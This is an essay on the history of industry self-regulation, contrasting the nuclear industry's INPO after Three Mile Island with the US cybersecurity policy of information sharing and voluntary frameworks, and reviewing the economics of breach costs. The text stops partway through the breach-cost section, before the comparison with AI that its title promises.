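# Why Repeated Cyberattacks Did Not Give Cybersecurity a Safety Institute Like Nuclear Power's, and What This Means for AI

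## How nuclear power came to police itself after Three Mile Island, 1979–1989

Through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), American electric utilities inspect one another's nuclear plants and press the weakest operators to improve. The utilities founded it in 1979, within a year of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cybersecurity has no comparable body, although its failures have been frequent and expensive. The NotPetya malware crippled companies around the world in 2017, and in 2020 intruders entered US government networks through software from the firm SolarWinds. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, shut it down after criminals locked some of the company's computers and demanded money. The United States responded mainly with government orders and a government review board, which has had no members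 since January 2025. Decades of cyber incidents have not produced a lasting institute as one nuclear accident did. The reasons matter for artificial intelligence, where harms so far have also been frequent and scattered.

Industry self-regulation means that firms in an industry jointly set rules for themselves and check that members follow them. INPO is an industry safety institute, a demanding form of self-regulation in which an industry runs and pays for a body that sets safety standards, inspects members and can put pressure on those that fall short. Three Mile Island was INPO's founding disaster, meaning a single event that leads an industry to create a lasting body to police itself.

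### The accident and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. Nobody died, and according to *Three Mile Island*, a summary by the Emirates' nuclear power company ENEC, the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public.

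President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission, as it is usually called, found that the fundamental problems were with people, not equipment. For example, Time's *Energy* reported that the operating company's training course for control room staff had met the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, but that the Kemeny Commission judged those rules "shallow". A utility could obey the law and still leave its operators unprepared for an accident. The commission wanted stricter government rules, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

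The utilities had begun work on their own safety body before the Kemeny Commission published its final report in October 1979. William Lee, chairman of the board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), told the NRC in March 1980 that the need for such a body had become clear to many in the industry in April and May of 1979. According to the transcript, the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), he also admitted that the industry had equated safety with compliance and had learned that this was wrong. In a talk published by the National Academies, an industry speaker said that a committee under the Atomic Industrial Forum, an association of nuclear organisations, recommended the institute, and that a steering committee then guided its creation. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* places INPO's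 incorporation before the commission's final report, while other accounts date its creation to December. Either way, the utilities did not act only because the commission told them to, though they could see that the government would demand something of them. On 7 December, Carter called on the industry to establish safety standards and monitor compliance.

INPO started with an $11 million budget for 1980. By March it had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Of the 64 companies eligible to pay dues, 54 had paid and none had refused. INPO's first president, Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine USS Nautilus.

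### How INPO works

The fullest public description of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the institute as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected all of them. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO.

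INPO's standards go beyond what the law requires. Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that INPO's "benchmarks of excellence" would describe the best performance in the industry and keep changing as INPO learned from incidents and inspections. In 1991, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a review by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found INPO's criteria broader and more demanding than the NRC's regulations. INPO tells utilities what results it expects and lets them decide how to achieve them. Its inspectors avoid checklists because these can lead a plant back into the habit Lee had described of treating compliance as safety.

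INPO fully inspects each site every two years. The team has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers who join for that one inspection and cannot come from the utility under review. The team spends two weeks reviewing data the plant sent in advance, then two weeks on site, where it watches operations and maintenance and tests the operators in simulator exercises. Writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president takes up to two more weeks. The plant must then respond to each reported problem with an action plan. If the plant is doing badly, INPO follows its progress more closely and arranges help from other plants. The inspectors on loan also take what they have seen back to their own utilities, which was one of Wilkinson's reasons for using them. INPO pays its own staff what utilities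 pay, which government inspectorates often cannot do. Its 2010 budget was $99 million.

INPO grades every site from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference each November, its president meets the utilities' chief executives alone in a private room and tells them every site's grade. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of sites held a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which one former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award. The conference still takes place, and the NRC's chairman appeared at it in November 2025, as Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) noted.

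INPO's grades have financial consequences for utilities through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers. NEIL pays for damage to a plant and for part of the cost of replacement electricity while a reactor is out of service. INPO's founders planned the connection from the beginning. They told the NRC in March 1980 that NEIL would start paying six months after an accident, at $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for a second year, for a premium of about $1.7 million a year per reactor. A utility could buy the insurance before INPO had inspected it, but keeping the coverage would probably come to depend on INPO's approval.

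INPO membership is legally voluntary, but NEIL's insurance terms make it close to compulsory in practice. By 2010 NEIL charged less to sites with top grades and required its policyholders to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight elsewhere. No utility had ever tried to prove this, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling expected NEIL's board to discuss soon whether to cancel the cover of any utility that left INPO.

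INPO has no legal authority over utilities, but the NRC can fine them or order them to shut down their reactors. Staff of the two bodies meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. Since 1990 the NRC's resident inspectors have had to read INPO's evaluation of their plant, though they may not keep a copy or use it as the basis for regulatory action.

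### Peach Bottom

The usual example of INPO's power over a lagging plant is the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Zack Pate, Wilkinson's successor as president of INPO, described the plant's history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), so the details are on record.

Pate's chronology begins in December 1984, when INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the chief executive. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 he met Everett privately in Philadelphia. The NRC's assessment that June described complacency and weak management. In October 1986, INPO's inspectors found some improvement and raised the grade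 from 5 to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after six General Electric engineers reported operators sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make the control room more professional, and they had first complained to its managers, without result. The legal ground for the order, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), was that the regulator no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

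At Everett's request, INPO then formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company sent its recovery plan to the NRC in August without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a board committee that the company's basic approach to running its reactors had not changed, and in September INPO's inspectors gave the plant another 5. When the inspectors presented their findings in October, Everett asked them, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December, after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, the company let INPO read the interviews from its internal investigation. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

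In his letter, Pate blamed the company's headquarters. He wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while no one in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He enclosed a copy for every director. Separately, he asked Everett to send or show the letter to NEIL, the plant's other utility owners, and the chairman and senior staff of the NRC. Austin told the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but he accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management. He resigned on 3 February and Everett retired on 13 April, according to a chronology that Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, compiled largely from press reports. The NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records that Everett's successor soon told the regulator that the shutdown order had been necessary. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989.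 A company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

Pate's own account of this episode supports a more modest view of INPO's strength than the oil spill commission took. The commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but whistleblowers and a federal order stopped the reactors. INPO had seen the trouble more than two years before the NRC acted, but its warnings did not fix it, and the plant ran for over a year after receiving the lowest grade. INPO had the most influence after the shutdown, when Pate refused to let the company blame its operators and went over the chief executive's head. Peer pressure brought down the leadership of a large utility, but the regulator was keeping the company's reactors idle at the time.

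### Why the utilities submitted to it

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard study of INPO, explains why companies accepted this treatment. Before 1979 each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", a phrase Rees took from industry officials. After Three Mile Island, the utilities understood that the public and the government would judge all of them by the worst of them. This shared reputation meant that one firm's accident damaged the standing of every firm in the industry, which made every chief executive a hostage to the least careful operator in the country. A utility could therefore protect itself only by helping to correct the others. In 1980 Lee told the NRC that the companies now understood their "interdependence".

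They had good reason for that fear. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the industry from expanding for three decades, and the share prices of other nuclear utilities fell after the accident. Some writers expect accidents in other industries to have similar effects. Trout (2025), for example, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry.

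Fear explains why the utilities founded INPO better than it explains why they kept supporting it after memories of the accident had faded. Rees attributes their continued support to what he calls communitarian regulation, in which the members of an industry come to hold one another to a shared standard of conduct. The private meeting of chief executives depends on this, since a bad grade carries no fine and hurts because the executives present accept the standard behind it.

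Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, looked beyond nuclear power. They argued that economists had largely ignored self-regulation because they study individuals more than groups, and that theorists of regulation had dismissed it too soon. The article examines five aspects of self-regulation, which can be read as conditions that help it succeed. An institution has to stand between individual firms and the state. The industry needs an "industrial morality", a shared sense of obligation that goes beyond each firm's immediate interest. Firms have to build responsibility into their own organisation. Pressure has to come from outside, and the state and third parties, such as insurers, have to be involved. Nuclear power met all five conditions, with the NRC acting for the state and NEIL as the insurer. Gunningham and Rees defended self-regulation only for some contexts, and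 nuclear power was an unusually favourable one.

Nuclear power's favourable circumstances became clear when the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered an INPO for the oil industry. It recommended a safety institute but warned against copying the entire nuclear model. Nuclear plants stand at a small number of fixed sites, use a few known designs, and need the government's permission at every stage. Oil companies are more varied and keep moving to new places with new equipment. They also worried that inspectors from rival firms would learn their technical secrets, and that courts might treat joint safety rules as a breach of competition law.

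A founding disaster also does not guarantee a strong institute. After the 1984 leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care. The American trade association can expel members that break its code. But the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research by Andrew King, which found that the programme had neither attracted the more responsible firms nor led its members to improve. King worries that regulators and the public may trust such programmes too much.

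The evidence for INPO's own effect is better, though not conclusive. By 2010 emergency shutdowns had become much rarer, and the oil spill commission reported that the industry had cut its rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. The commission credited INPO with part of the improvement. Nobody can say how much, because the NRC's oversight also changed after 1979 and every utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

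### Secrecy and candour

Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that INPO's evaluations would be part of the public record, but INPO soon kept them confidential. By 1991 the evaluations went to member utilities and to NEIL, and the NRC could read them only if it did not publish them. INPO is criticized mainly for this secrecy.

The GAO auditors found that INPO's confidentiality had kept some safety information from the public. When the NRC learns of a fault that might affect several plants, it normally issues a public notice, and around 1990 it issued about 90 a year. In about 12 cases over two years, NRC staff dropped a notice because INPO had already warned the utilities in a confidential report. One case involved relief valves with wrong settings at three plants, a defect that could disable a safety system. The public could read utilities' reports on individual events, but did not learn that the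 NRC thought the problem might affect other plants. The auditors advised the NRC to publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the utilities. They found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 it had cut back one kind of management inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the regulator had failed to address problems INPO had raised (Energy Daily, *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*). The Union of Concerned Scientists asked whether a body funded by the industry could judge it impartially. During the Peach Bottom shutdown, even the governor of Pennsylvania could not get INPO's files on request. In September 1988 the state ordered the company and INPO to hand over their files.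 The company appealed, and five months later the two sides agreed on confidential access.

INPO's officials defended confidentiality to the GAO by saying that plant staff would speak less freely if the findings were public. They also said that a utility that feared public criticism would become defensive and do what the rules required instead of aiming higher. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990) recounts that witnesses from both INPO and the NRC made the same argument under oath when Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project sued for access to INPO reports. INPO added that if it lost, it would fight any attempt to compel it to supply reports. It won in 1992, when the appeals court held that the government may withhold commercial information that a company has supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish, according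 to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

Secrecy plausibly makes operators more candid, and inspectors depend heavily on what operators choose to tell them. But everyone who testified to its value had an interest in keeping it, and INPO has never tested the claim by publishing its evaluations. Peach Bottom also suggests that the argument has limits. Confidential warnings to the chief executive achieved little between 1984 and 1987. Pate got results after he had shared his warnings with the directors, the co-owners, the insurer and the regulator, and after his letter had become public.

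### A yardstick for later bodies

Five features of INPO did most of the work, and they make a yardstick for the bodies that other industries have set up:

1. All firms belong. Shared reputation gives members no protection from a careless firm outside the body. INPO faces this problem again with new reactor companies: of nine in a federal pilot programme, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.
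2. The standards are detailed. They tell a firm what good practice looks like in each part of its work, and they ask for more than the legal minimum.
3. People from outside the firm inspect it. They know the trade well enough to see through a good presentation, and they go and look for themselves instead of accepting a questionnaire.
4. The results reach top management. A chief executive sees the firm's grade, knows that other chief executives see it too, and has the power to spend money on the problem.
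5. A real sanction follows if the firm does nothing. It may be a higher insurance premium, the loss of cover, exclusion from something the firm needs, or a regulator's order. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a survey of research across several industries, ranks a direct penalty for non-compliance above every other condition for success.

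## From the first internet worm to voluntary information sharing, 1988–2014

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began copying itself across the internet, then mainly a researchers' network of about 60,000 computers. The Morris worm needed no help from users to spread. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that it collected information about other machines and users from each computer it entered, then used this information to break into more. It got in through flaws in two common programs, by guessing passwords, and through a feature that let users move between trusted machines without a password. The worm destroyed no files, but copies accumulated on infected computers until the machines slowed drastically. Programmers at Berkeley published repairs for both flaws within two days, and most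 sites were clean by the evening of 4 November.

No one was responsible for counting the computers the worm infected, and the usual figure of 6,000, a tenth of the internet, is little more than a guess. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), the figure reportedly came from applying an estimated infection rate of 10 per cent at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to the whole network, although other sites had different shares of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the internet put the number of infected computers between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

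### A response centre without authority

The Defense Department's reviewers treated the worm largely as a failure of communication. A warning posted from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, in the same city, according to a chronology in the department's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). Many sites had disconnected from the network to escape the worm, which made it harder to send them fixes. An informal "old boy network" of computer scientists had beaten the worm with little help from officials, and the government wanted a centre that could reach such people at any hour.

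Soon after the worm, William Scherlis, an official at the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November 1988, a senior DARPA official ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh (Claims Journal, *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*, 2015). DARPA funded the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which began with five people and more than 100 outside specialists on call. DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise for so many kinds of computer and network, and that solutions had to come from "an organized community response of experts". CERT could make recommendations, but the GAO auditors noted that it had no authority.

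Inspectors would have found many problems. The auditors described easily guessed passwords, system managers who did the job part-time alongside their own research, and software fixes that nobody installed. Within weeks of the worm, intruders entered a computer at Mitre, a research corporation, through a flaw that Berkeley had sent out a fix for in October. Mitre's staff had installed the fix on many of their machines but missed the one the intruders entered.

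But there was no industry to set up an inspectorate, as the nuclear utilities had. Universities, laboratories and agencies ran the computers, five federal agencies helped pay for the networks, and no one was in charge of the internet as a whole. Software vendors might have organised themselves, but their customers bore the losses, which were mostly staff time. Officials of one large vendor told GAO's auditors that sending a fix to thousands of users could cost a company millions of dollars. GAO proposed that a group of federal agencies set policy for internet security, which again meant government coordination.

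A proposal closer to an industry safety institute came two years later. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) recommended a private, non-profit Information Security Foundation. The foundation would have written a set of generally accepted security principles, modeled on accounting standards, tested products against them, published the results and kept a record of incidents. The report's expert committee wanted the foundation to pay competitive salaries, to be funded mainly by subscriptions and testing fees, and to be free of vendors' control, because it did not expect vendors to lead. The committee warned that more government regulation might follow if industry did nothing.

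The foundation would have been quite different from INPO because it would have examined products rather than the companies that used them, but it would still have had written standards and independent testers. Nobody founded it, and most industries were not regulated either. The National Research Council returned to the subject in 2002, when its *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* found that "not much has changed with respect to security as it is practiced".

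### Information sharing as national policy

By the late 1990s, private companies owned most of the networks, power lines and payment systems that the United States depended on. President Bill Clinton responded in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which the White House explained to the public in *The Clinton Administration's Policy on Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1998). The directive made market incentives "the first choice" for protecting infrastructure and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market". Even then, agencies were to look for alternatives to direct regulation.

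Clinton's officials also encouraged companies to create an information-sharing centre, or ISAC, to exchange warnings about threats. According to a summary by the Office of Justice Programs, the centre was to gather and analyse information from private companies and pass it to industry and to a new FBI threat centre. The directive described one centre, but industries set up their own, starting with the banks in 1999.

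An ISAC's daily work is to turn members' reports of threats into alerts. For example, a bank's security staff may find a fraudulent email that carries malicious software. They send the ISAC a copy, with the internet addresses that the software contacts. The ISAC's analysts remove the bank's name, compare the report with others, judge how serious the threat is and alert the members, who can then block the same addresses. Labels on the alert show members who they may share it with. ISACs also hold regular calls and run exercises in which members practise responding to an attack.

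This is useful work, and INPO also circulates warnings to its members. Against the five-part yardstick drawn from INPO, however, an ISAC scores poorly:

- Membership is voluntary and patchy. In a submission to the Commerce Department, the Internet Security Alliance (2011), a business group, wrote that the vast majority of small and medium-sized organisations either stayed out of such groups or lacked the resources to use what they received.
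- The alerts describe attacks. They do not amount to a standard for how a well-run company should protect itself.
- No one inspects the members, so an ISAC knows only what each company chooses to report.
- The alerts go to security staff, and there is no grade for a chief executive to see or for rivals to compare.
- A company can neglect its security for years without any penalty from its ISAC.

The Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises Congress, listed the private sector's "ability and willingness" to share information with the government among the open questions about Clinton's directive. A company that reported a break-in risked bad publicity and lawsuits. In 2002 Congress exempted information that companies volunteered about critical infrastructure from public release. INPO had won a similar protection in court ten years earlier. But unlike INPO, which offered secrecy in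 return for access to the plants, ISACs offered companies secrecy without asking for access.

President George W. Bush continued this approach. In its 2003 national strategy, the White House said that regulation would "not become a primary means of securing cyberspace". It argued that broad rules would set a lowest common denominator, that technology would soon overtake them, and that they might leave companies with weaker and more uniform defences. In his introductory letter, Bush called public-private partnership the strategy's "cornerstone". *Cyber Plans Future Bleak* (Fisher, 2003) reported complaints that the strategy gave companies few incentives to act. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it avoided every hard choice because its drafters had sought consensus. In *American Cyberspace*, Schneier (2003) added that the attackers, the one crucial party, were not part of the discussions.

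### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

The most serious attempt to replace this policy with rules began in February 2012, when Senators Joseph Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced the Cybersecurity Act with Democratic colleagues. It would have let the Department of Homeland Security designate the systems whose failure could cause mass casualties or catastrophic economic damage, and set security goals for them. Owners could have chosen how to meet the goals, but they would have had to certify that they had done so or submit an outside assessment, and they could have faced civil penalties.

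The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, fought the bill, and Senator John McCain led the Republican opposition with a rival bill focused on information sharing. In July the sponsors dropped the mandatory standards. Under the new version, industry groups would propose security practices, a government council would approve them, and companies that adopted them would receive benefits such as protection from punitive damages after an attack.

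The Chamber still objected that a voluntary programme could turn into regulation. This concern had some basis, since the bill would have let agencies that already regulated an industry make the practices compulsory there. On 2 August, a motion to end debate won 52 votes to 46, eight short of the 60 it needed. A second attempt in November also fell short, by 51 votes to 47.

The year before, in March 2011, the Chamber, the Internet Security Alliance, two technology associations and one civil liberties group had published a joint paper, which Route Fifty's *Cyber groups* summarised. They argued that a partnership already existed and that government mandates would "erode trust, threaten privacy and undermine voluntary cooperation". The Internet Security Alliance added that companies' systems differed too much, and changed too fast, for any one set of standards. It saw no evidence that regulation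 produced better security than incentives did, and it feared that foreign customers would leave American suppliers if they suspected the US government of reaching into company networks.

The two sides held much the same positions six years later, when Forno and Hobson (2018) debated the question in *Should the Government Require Companies to Meet Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Infrastructure*. Anne Hobson, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that compliance could give managers a false sense of security and draw money away from better defences. She wanted companies to bear the full cost of a breach so that they would have reason to learn from one another. Richard Forno, who directs a cybersecurity programme at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, replied that companies answer to their shareholders and like self-regulation partly because it keeps problems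 "inside the family". He thought a yearly checklist would not be enough, and proposed a light set of rules based on existing standards, with fines or liability for failure and perhaps random on-site inspections. He wanted government to share the cost because it had also allowed these systems to go online without much thought for security.

The economic argument for intervention is that protecting infrastructure is a public good. In *Critical Infrastructure, Cybersecurity, and Market Failure*, Chung (2018) explains that a company which pays for better security cannot charge everyone who benefits, so it buys too little. About 85 per cent of American critical infrastructure is privately owned, and the law required few of its owners to reach any particular level of security.

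Industry largely accepted this. Larry Clinton, the Internet Security Alliance's president, said that businesses judged risk financially, while the government had to defend the country. His organisation also pointed out that a careful company could be harmed through a careless one connected to it. The main dispute was over who should pay for the extra security. The business groups wanted tax credits, grants and protection from lawsuits, but the first version of the bill would have left the owners to pay most of the cost.

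INPO's founders had shared Hobson's worry about compliance, but they responded with tougher standards and inspectors. The business groups of 2011 offered nothing similar. The Internet Security Alliance did want an independent, government-funded laboratory, but it would have tested which standards worked, not which companies met them. Industry had a good case against detailed technical rules, which do age quickly, but its case against the broad goals and outside assessment that the Senate bill had first proposed was weaker.

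### The NIST Framework and the fading threat of regulation

After the bill failed, President Barack Obama instead issued an executive order, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013). He ordered agencies to give companies more and better information about threats and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no regulatory power over companies, to write a voluntary framework with industry's help.

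NIST published its Framework in February 2014. It divides security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under each function it lists results that a company should achieve, such as an inventory of its devices, and refers to existing standards that explain how. A company describes its current security, sets a target and works toward it. The Framework supplied the common standard that ISACs lacked, though in general terms. It came with no inspectors, and a company could ignore it without penalty. A year later, in the White House's *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015), Obama called for more sharing groups, which companies could form by region or around any other common interest.

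The Senate's vote also weakened the threat of regulation, a threat that had helped sustain the nuclear arrangement. In 1979 the utilities had expected harsher rules if they did nothing, but in 2014 most companies that ran critical infrastructure had reason to expect no such rules. Two presidents had promised to rely on the market, and Congress had rejected even a voluntary programme. In May 2014, after several agencies had reviewed their rules, the White House concluded that existing requirements and voluntary partnerships were enough. An industry that does not expect regulation gains little by building an institute to prevent it. Pipeline operators, for example, faced no compulsory federal cybersecurity rules until 2021.

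Electricity was an important exception. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and Congress responded by making the industry's reliability standards compulsory. The federal energy regulator approved compulsory cybersecurity standards in 2008. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-based body, writes the standards, audits the companies, and can fine them with the regulator's backing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required cybersecurity plans from nuclear plants since 2009. Both industries already had a regulator, and both cases are evidence against the claim that computer systems are too varied for common standards and outside inspection.

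### Waiting for a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Throughout these years, officials and experts predicted that a single attack would change everything. In June 1991 Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, told a House subcommittee that poorly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to occur". The same year the National Research Council warned that the country had been lucky so far and that "our luck will soon run out", a passage it reprinted in 2002. The best-known warning came in October 2012, when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. He urged Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act, but the Senate blocked it again a month later.

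Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, and Michael Middleton traced the phrase from 1991 to 2016. Throughout that period, speakers nearly always used it to mean an attack with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did most to spread the idea, and journalists repeated it without much scrutiny, although the officials were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence. Lawson had earlier compared such scenarios with real blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing, and concluded that societies seldom panic or collapse as the forecasts assume.

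The forecast made ordinary incidents look minor. This began with the Morris worm, when the Department of Defense reviewers were relieved to have escaped a "major catastrophe" and turned to the more destructive viruses that might come later. Chung opens with the data breaches at the retailers Target and Home Depot, grants that such incidents harm millions of people, then moves on to "more serious threats" to infrastructure. Smaller attacks were also easy to miss. The National Research Council observed in 2002 that a break-in, unlike a plane crash, may leave nothing for the public to see, and that victims preferred to hide it. It added that companies spent too little on security because serious attacks were rare and they could not be sure the spending would pay off.

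The argument over mandatory standards continued even after hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid in December 2015, cutting off electricity to about 230,000 people, though only for several hours. Hobson cited the attack as proof that such attacks were real but still opposed mandatory standards, partly because American infrastructure has so many different owners and systems that one attack could hardly bring down a whole sector.

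It is hard to say how much the wait for a catastrophe delayed reform. Lawson and Middleton studied what people said, not why senators voted as they did, and the Chamber's opposition may be enough to explain the 2012 defeat. But Pearl Harbor was unlike the accident that led to INPO. Three Mile Island embarrassed the nuclear industry by exposing failings that other utilities might share, whereas Pearl Harbor was an enemy attack. After a similar cyberattack, the company attacked would look like a victim and the public would turn to the armed forces for protection, so other companies would have little reason to inspect one another.

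## What a breach costs a company and its rivals: research since 2001

After 2014 most American companies still decided for themselves how much security to buy, based largely on what a breach would cost them. Whether a company also wants its competitors inspected depends on what their breaches would cost it. Researchers began to study these costs in the early 2000s. People sometimes date the subject from a talk that Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, gave in December 2001. In *Security Economics*, Anderson gave a more complex history that also included work at Berkeley with the economist Hal Varian and a first workshop in June 2002.

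### Who pays for weak security

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

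Ordinary computer users have even less reason to prevent harm to strangers. In early 2000, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian pointed out that people might happily pay $100 for software that protected their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 to stop those machines from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

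Software companies have their own reasons to neglect security. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the first product to attract many users tends to keep them. Security work delays the launch and makes it harder for outside developers to write the applications that draw users in. Anderson therefore considered it "perfectly rational" in many markets to ship a product early and fix it in later versions.

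Buyers could punish such companies only if they could recognise a secure product. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. No one sells a good car at that price, so buyers learn to expect bad cars and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, added that software vendors often do not know how secure their own products are. Buyers who cannot check a claim of security have no reason to pay more for it, so vendors have little reason to invest in security.

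Independent inspection is the obvious remedy, and its value depends heavily on who hires the inspector. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products that it planned to rely on. A European scheme, and later the international Common Criteria, had the vendor pay a commercial laboratory, so vendors looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them.

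Website certificates had a similar problem. Companies had created them partly to head off government regulation, but dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal of approval. Research by Benjamin Edelman, which Anderson and Moore describe, found that about 3 per cent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 per cent of those certified by one large vendor.

INPO's members also pay for their own inspections. But a utility cannot switch to a more lenient institute, and the other members have reason to want a strict one because they share a reputation. A company that buys a security certificate has no peers with a similar stake in how strictly it is inspected.

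Anderson and Moore used a medieval city to explain when one party's carelessness endangers the rest. If each family guards one stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it, and adding families makes it less safe. Some security problems work this way because one careless programmer can leave a hole in a whole product. In others, such as testing software for flaws, everyone's efforts add up, and each party is tempted to rely on the rest. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal showed that such situations can end with everyone investing in protection or no one doing so, depending on how well the parties coordinate. This supports forming a joint body if the losses are large enough for companies to care.

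### What an incident costs the company

The NIST Framework of 2014 was voluntary, so companies needed a reason to adopt it. Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation looked for a financial one in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), which analysed about 12,000 incidents from a private database, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing. A typical incident cost the company about $200,000, roughly what it spent on computer security in a year and about 0.4 per cent of its estimated annual revenue. Romanosky said that an attack may be bad for its victims, but "it doesn't change the behavior or strategy of a company" (Insurance Journal, 2016).

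Other estimates were much higher. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 314 companies in ten countries and put the average cost of a data breach at $3.5 million in 2014. Romanosky's sample covered many kinds of incident, and the figure drawn from it was for a typical one. A few very expensive breaches can raise an average far above the typical cost.

Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, accepted that companies' costs were low but objected that the figures left out other people's losses. He took the gap between the two as evidence of a market failure that governments needed to correct. The gap also discourages self-regulation, because a company that expects to lose 0.4 per cent of its revenue has little reason to admit a team of inspectors, however much its customers lose.

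Losses have apparently grown since then. *IRIS 2025* (2025), by the security research firm Cyentia, put the median loss at almost $3 million, up from $190,000 about 15 years earlier. It also found that an organisation's annual chance of an incident had almost quadrupled since 2008, but had halved for organisations with more than $100 billion in revenue. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) repeated the median figures and added that the costliest tenth of incidents in 2024 averaged more than $28 million.

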